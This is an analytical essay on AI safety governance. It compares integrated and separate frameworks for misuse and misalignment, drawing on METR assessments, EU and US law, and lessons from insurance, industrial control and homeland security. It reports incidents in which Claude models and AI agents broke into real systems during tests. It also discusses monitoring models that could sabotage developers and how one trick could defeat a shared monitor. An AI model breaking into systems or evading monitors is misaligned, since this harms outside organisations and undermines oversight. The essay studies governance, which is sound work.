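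A numerical trigger helps little when the measurement is this uncertain. METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than its observations of current ones.

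Readers cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but the public cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

Still, Mowshowitz admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong to doubt the reports' value, because the August report disclosed so much that was new. It revealed, for example, that unmonitored agents had had access to sensitive resources, which no threshold would have required Anthropic to disclose.

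### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside assessors lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

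OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough for this role. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors this close to a client. Gyges also considers METR understaffed, and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection seems the most serious, because a bank has no such power over its government supervisor.

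Preparing for outside review can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth in August, when staff assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, identified a set that their first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases as severe.

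Amodei wants embedded assessors to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents and to help assess alignment. They would address misuse mainly by checking the commitments. An assessor could look up whether the weapons classifiers were running on the day a model went on sale, but would need weeks to decide whether an overall judgement of risk was sound. Firm triggers therefore become more useful once someone independent can see the records.

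### What the laws require in one framework

Legislators have mostly chosen a single framework for severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's Code of Practice and the main US state laws share the same core. Under each, developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted or summarised version, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The Code is voluntary and spells out how to meet the broad duties in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

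| | Risks | Outside checks | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Outside evaluation, unless a similar model is already considered safe or no suitable expert is available | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
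| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | As in SB 53 |

Penalties differ far more than duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a global turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

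The laws also let a company treat each risk differently within its single framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, shows how a layered framework might do this, with firm triggers for both misuse and misalignment. Before releasing a model that could help novices make biological weapons, the developer would verify the identity of users who want advanced help, and confirm that thousands of hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak. If a model could sabotage the developer's own work, the developer would monitor the model's reasoning and limit its permissions before using it internally.

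The US laws cover less misuse than a reader of their lists might expect. Their threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage leaves out most fraud and all but the most extreme hacking. Their cyberattack category also focuses on attacks that a model carries out with little human control, so it might not cover a criminal who directed a model step by step. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes violations of fundamental rights.

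Employees provide another check. Anthropic shows the unredacted Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance and has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy. CSIS finds whistleblower protections in the Code, SB 53 and SB 315, but New York's legislators removed them from the RAISE Act.

Legal duties may also discourage ambitious promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the state can enforce every firm trigger in it. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic calls its Roadmap goals non-binding to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic's separate compliance framework presumably has a similar effect, since California can enforce it, while the Responsible Scaling Policy depends mostly on the company's reputation. Calvin says the compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use, which is where the 2026 incidents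 happened. If he is right, the law is weakest there.

### The EU's planned investigations

The incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations may lead to the first major test of the European rules. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

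Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The outcome could therefore depend on whether a test counts as testing in real-world conditions if the company meant to keep it in a closed environment but it reached real businesses.

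If the lawyers are right, the Act will hold companies to account for misuse much better than for misalignment. Most misuse happens after release because it requires customers, whereas a misaligned model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A company might then have a legal reason to keep separate frameworks, with a strict one for models on the market and a looser one for models still in testing.

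### Duplicated paperwork or too much discretion

Separate frameworks create extra work. Anthropic already has several documents to keep consistent with one another, and a separate misuse framework would add one more. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports overlap with the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires and with the reports under the EU Code.

Unclear responsibility is a more serious problem than paperwork. Suppose an AI agent brings down part of a power grid. Under the EU Code, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may not know by then whether a customer ordered the attack, the model acted on its own or an engineer made a mistake. Separate teams might each wait for the other to find out. With a single incident process, the company can report at once, because the deadline depends on the harm, not the cause.

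The main danger of a single framework is the discretion it gives companies. A company that has to reach one conclusion about its overall risk can let a reassuring chapter on misalignment make up for a weak one on weapons, and outsiders will struggle to tell. Companies also have few internal checks to prevent this, given the low marks for governance that most of them received from Stelling and colleagues.

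A company can limit its discretion without writing a second framework. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Both promises would cost little, and an outside assessor could check them against payroll records and board minutes. For misuse, a company can go further and commit to specific safeguards before release, as Anthropic still does for chemical and biological weapons. For other risks, such as sabotage by a model, nobody yet knows which safeguard would work. In those cases, a published argument that outsiders can examine is more useful than a trigger for an undefined standard. Anthropic's old policy had such a trigger for ASL-4, which it never fully specified.

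## What other industries found when they combined or separated risks

AI companies' frameworks are too new for anyone to have measured which kind prevents more misuse. Other fields have faced similar choices for longer, and researchers have studied some of the results. The most useful comparisons are with insurers that manage all their risks together, industrial plants that must prevent both accidents and attacks, and a US government department that handles both hurricanes and terrorism.

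How far other industries' experience applies to AI misuse depends on whether an opponent adapts to the safeguards, whether risk can be estimated from past losses, whether an outside regulator checks the work, and how fast the technology changes.

| Field | Adaptive opponent | Record of past losses | Outside regulator | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Mainly in fraud | Long | Yes | Fairly stable |
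| Industrial control systems | In attacks, not accidents | Good for faults, thin for attacks | Depends on the industry | Changes slowly |
| Homeland security | In terrorism, not natural disasters | Good for disasters, thin for terrorism | None, but Congress can order reviews | Mixed |
| AI misuse | Yes | Thin, especially for severe harm | New, and mostly for severe risks | Changes within months |

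### Insurers that manage all their risks together

Enterprise risk management is the general business version of an integrated framework. Senior managers look at all of a company's risks together instead of leaving each department to handle its own. For example, an insurer may sell both life insurance and annuities, which pay customers an income until they die. If people live longer than expected, the insurer loses money on annuities but gains on life insurance. Two departments working separately might each pay for protection against a risk that the other already offsets.

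Most studies measure the benefit of enterprise risk management by the company's value to investors, usually as the ratio of its market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2015), in *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, summarise their study of 117 listed US insurers, 23 of which adopted the approach between 1998 and 2005. The ratio was about 4% higher on average for adopters, and about 20% higher after Hoyt and Liebenberg controlled for other differences between the companies.

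This comparison is difficult because better-run companies may adopt enterprise risk management first. The adopters were larger and had less debt than the other insurers. Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by estimating each company's decision to adopt together with the effect of adopting. Their adjustments made the gap between adopters and other insurers five times as large, so most of the apparent benefit depends on the statistical model being right. Only 60 of their 687 yearly observations came from companies that had already adopted it.

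Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. Bohnert, Gatzert and colleagues (2018) found that European insurers with high-quality risk management were worth about 6.5% more. Lin, Wen and Yu (2010), in *Enterprise Risk Management*, found that US property and casualty insurers that adopted enterprise risk management were worth 11% less. *The effect of Enterprise Risk Management on the risk and the performance*, a study of Spanish companies outside finance, found no link between the approach and either performance or a lower chance of bankruptcy. A systematic review by Zheng, Hafizuddin-Syah and colleagues, *Mapping the influence of enterprise risk management*, concludes that the approach generally improves performance, particularly in mature programmes, but acknowledges mixed results.

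*Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2010) came closest to separating the benefit of integration from that of good risk management in general. It used Standard & Poor's 2008 risk management ratings of 82 listed insurers. Insurers on the third of five levels had strong controls for individual risks but no well-developed process for weighing those risks together. Insurers on the top two levels had both.

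Company value rose up to the third level but not beyond it. Insurers on the fourth level were worth almost exactly as much as those on the third, after McShane and colleagues controlled for size, debt and other differences. Only 19 insurers had reached the top two levels, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also covers only one year, during a financial crisis. Still, the result suggests that a company should get its individual controls working before it spends much on combining them. For an AI developer, that would mean building good filters and tests for misuse first.

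Some parts of an integrated process may be worth more than others. A 2015 study by Grace, Leverty and colleagues found that a dedicated risk manager improved insurers' operating performance, and that having that manager report to the board or chief executive added value. This supports sharing governance across risks, as the five AI companies with layered frameworks mostly do.

### What happened when regulators required it

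Company value is a poor guide to whether a framework protects other people. The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, a rule that US states introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, provides a better test. It requires larger insurers to assess all their risks together and report on the process each year. States adopted it at different times and exempted insurers with less than $500 million in annual premiums, so researchers could compare insurers subject to the rule with similar insurers that were exempt or not yet covered. This comparison largely avoids the bias that arises when better-run companies choose to adopt first.

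Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?*, used this method to study 139 listed insurers from 2007 to 2019. They counted the penalties that state regulators imposed for mistreating customers, such as by overcharging them or miscalculating their claims. After the rule took effect, an insurer's chance of receiving such a penalty in a given year rose by 6.5 percentage points. The increase began about two years later and lasted more than five years.

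Hills and colleagues think managers had overestimated what misconduct would cost the company, and that some decided the risk was worth taking once they had to work out the cost. One insurer's internal report from 2014 rated the likelihood of regulatory trouble as medium but its impact as low. The increase in misconduct occurred only among insurers that regulators had penalised before.

It seems less likely that penalties rose because the rule helped regulators catch more misconduct. Each insurer sent its report only to its main state regulator, and the clear increase in penalties was in other states. Other violations, such as those of employment law, did not increase. The evidence that managers changed their calculations is still indirect, and this is a working paper about one industry.

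The same rule made insurers more careful with their own money. *Risk Management, Product Offerings, and Consumer Surplus* (2025) examines the rule's effect on annuities, some of which guarantee customers a minimum return even if markets fall. Insurers offered fewer risky guarantees and charged more for the riskiest products, because they had underestimated how much the guarantees could cost them. This made the insurers more stable but left customers worse off.

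Together, the two studies suggest that insurers reduced the risks they bore themselves and tolerated more of the risks that fell on customers. Hills and colleagues found the rise in misconduct mainly among insurers that had reduced their overall risk, which fits this explanation.

These studies are a serious warning for integrated AI frameworks, although they concern misconduct by companies rather than misuse by their customers. If a developer measured misuse by its cost to the company rather than to the victims, a more accurate estimate of that cost could lead it to spend less on preventing scams. Developers can avoid this by measuring harm to victims directly, including harm too small to meet the thresholds for severe risk.

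### The door that must open in a fire

Engineers who design industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, pipelines and power stations, distinguish safety (avoiding unintended failures) from security (preventing deliberate attacks). *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how the two goals can conflict, using the example of a door. Locking it keeps burglars out but may trap people in a fire.

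A lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds would let people out, but an intruder could set off the alarm to get in. Safety and security engineers who work separately might each miss the risk that the other handles. AI developers could face a similar conflict. A filter that blocks hacking requests might also cut off a hospital's security staff while they were trying to stop an attack, so the developer might exempt them. Criminals would then have a reason to steal a hospital's login details.

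*A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) provides a classification that Kolb and colleagues also use, in which safety and security measures can conflict, reinforce each other, depend on each other or have no effect on each other. A company gains most from joint planning when the measures conflict or depend on each other, and little when they are independent, because the teams then have nothing to coordinate.

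Safety and security have kept separate standards, including IEC 61508 for safety and IEC 62443 for security. According to Control Design's *Safety vs. security* (2024), safety analysts weigh how likely and how severe a failure would be, while security analysts assume that someone will eventually break in.

Engineers calculate the risks of accidents and attacks differently. They draw fault trees for accidents and attack trees to show the routes an attacker could take. Suppose a door can fail to keep people out because of a faulty lock (10% probability) or a faulty hinge (5%). If the faults are independent, a fault tree gives a 14.5% chance of at least one (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.05). If the same figures were an attacker's chances of success by each route, an attack tree would give 10%, because the attacker would choose the better route.

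Suppose the engineers replace the hinge with one that never fails. The chance of an accidental failure drops from 14.5% to 10%, but the attacker's chance of success is still 10%, because the attacker would pick the lock either way. A change that makes accidents much less likely may therefore do nothing to stop attacks. AI developers face the same problem when they fix several minor jailbreaks but leave the easiest one in place.

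Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 methods for analysing safety and security together. Most extended fault trees or attack trees, and none had a new way to represent how safety and security interact or to measure the trade-off between them. One method treats faults and attacks as the same kind of event. This lets engineers keep using their existing software, but they can no longer see when a safety measure has weakened security. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interaction between safety and security was "still ill-understood", despite growing research on it.

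Trade publications for engineers recommend using one process for safety and security but are more cautious about sharing equipment between them. Control Global's *Safety and security* argues that addressing both from the start avoids a second, costly search for weaknesses later. But if a plant combines its control system with its safety system, one security flaw could affect both. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it used a single model to monitor both customers and its own AI agents, because a trick that fooled the model could defeat both sets of safeguards.

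Joint planning cannot anticipate every conflict. Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* recommends that every organisation have a default rule for unforeseen ones, since an operator may have to act in the middle of the night without time to consult anyone. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving top-priority alerts is a rule of this kind.

In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis attribute the conflicts partly to differences in technique and professional culture. They propose building on defence in depth, a principle both fields accept, which calls for several layers of protection in case one fails. Anthropic already follows this principle in its safeguards against weapons.

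Kolb and colleagues compared methods of analysis, not accident or attack rates at the plants that use them. The engineering literature is therefore better evidence about where a combined process can go wrong than about how much harm it prevents. Its examples of conflict apply well to AI because both fields face attackers who look for the weakest point. Its numbers are less applicable because engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from years of records, while an AI developer may replace its model before it has a year of data.

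### Hurricanes and terrorists

The US Department of Homeland Security has to prepare for both natural disasters and terrorism. At the request of Congress, an expert committee of the National Research Council examined whether the department could assess them together. The committee's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes close to the state of the art. It found none of the other methods it examined adequate for making decisions.

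The difference came partly from the available evidence. Analysts of natural hazards can draw on historical data and physical models, whereas large terrorist attacks are rare. The department's model of biological terrorism needed far more expert estimates than existing knowledge could support. AI developers have the same difficulty when they ask experts how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. They could build a much better record of common crimes such as phishing.

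The committee also criticised the department for applying one formula too broadly. The formula multiplies the threat (how likely an attack or disaster is), the vulnerability (how likely it is to cause damage) and the consequences. This works only if the three are independent, but terrorists can change their plans in response to defences.

For example, suppose two railway stations each have a 1% chance of an attack per year. Each attack has a 50% chance of success, and a successful one would kill 100 people. The expected number of deaths per year is 0.5 per station, or 1 in total. If the government protects one station so that an attack there would succeed only 10% of the time, the total falls to 0.6 according to the formula. But if the terrorists respond by moving all their attacks to the other station, its yearly chance of an attack doubles to 2%, and the total is still 1. By contrast, strengthening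 buildings in one city does not make an earthquake more likely in another.

Criminals who use AI can also switch targets or switch to another company's model. A developer that uses the same formula for misuse and accidents could therefore greatly overestimate how well its misuse safeguards work. The committee recommended methods, such as game theory, that model how an attacker responds.

The National Research Council also advised the department not to combine all its risks into a single measure. It considered such a measure impractical and likely to mislead, because the harms differ too much in kind and some are much more uncertain than others. It preferred to analyse each risk separately and compare the results without converting them into a common unit. This approach is close to a layered framework, and it is a reason not to give an AI company one risk budget for everything from fraud to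 bioweapons.

The department had started setting up an integrated process for managing risk, but the committee had not yet seen any improvement from it. Similar processes in industry usually take several years to show benefits. AI companies revise their frameworks so often that they may not keep one long enough to see those benefits.

The committee also rejected a proposal for a national chief risk officer, because no single office could maintain the expertise needed for so many risks. An AI company faces a narrower range of risks than a national government, so one senior risk officer is more realistic there. But that officer would still depend on specialists in biology, hacking and fraud.

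This was an expert review of methods and did not measure whether separate analysis saved lives. The department's methods may also have improved since 2010. But the review's reasoning about adaptive opponents still applies to AI misuse, because it depends on how attackers behave and not on the technology of the time.

The committee was more optimistic about using a single analysis to compare options for reducing risk. A stronger bridge, for instance, may withstand both a flood and a bomb, and planners can count both benefits without deciding how a flood compares with an attack. An AI developer could likewise plan its spending on shared measures, such as protecting a model's weights, without deciding how many scams are as bad as one biological attack.
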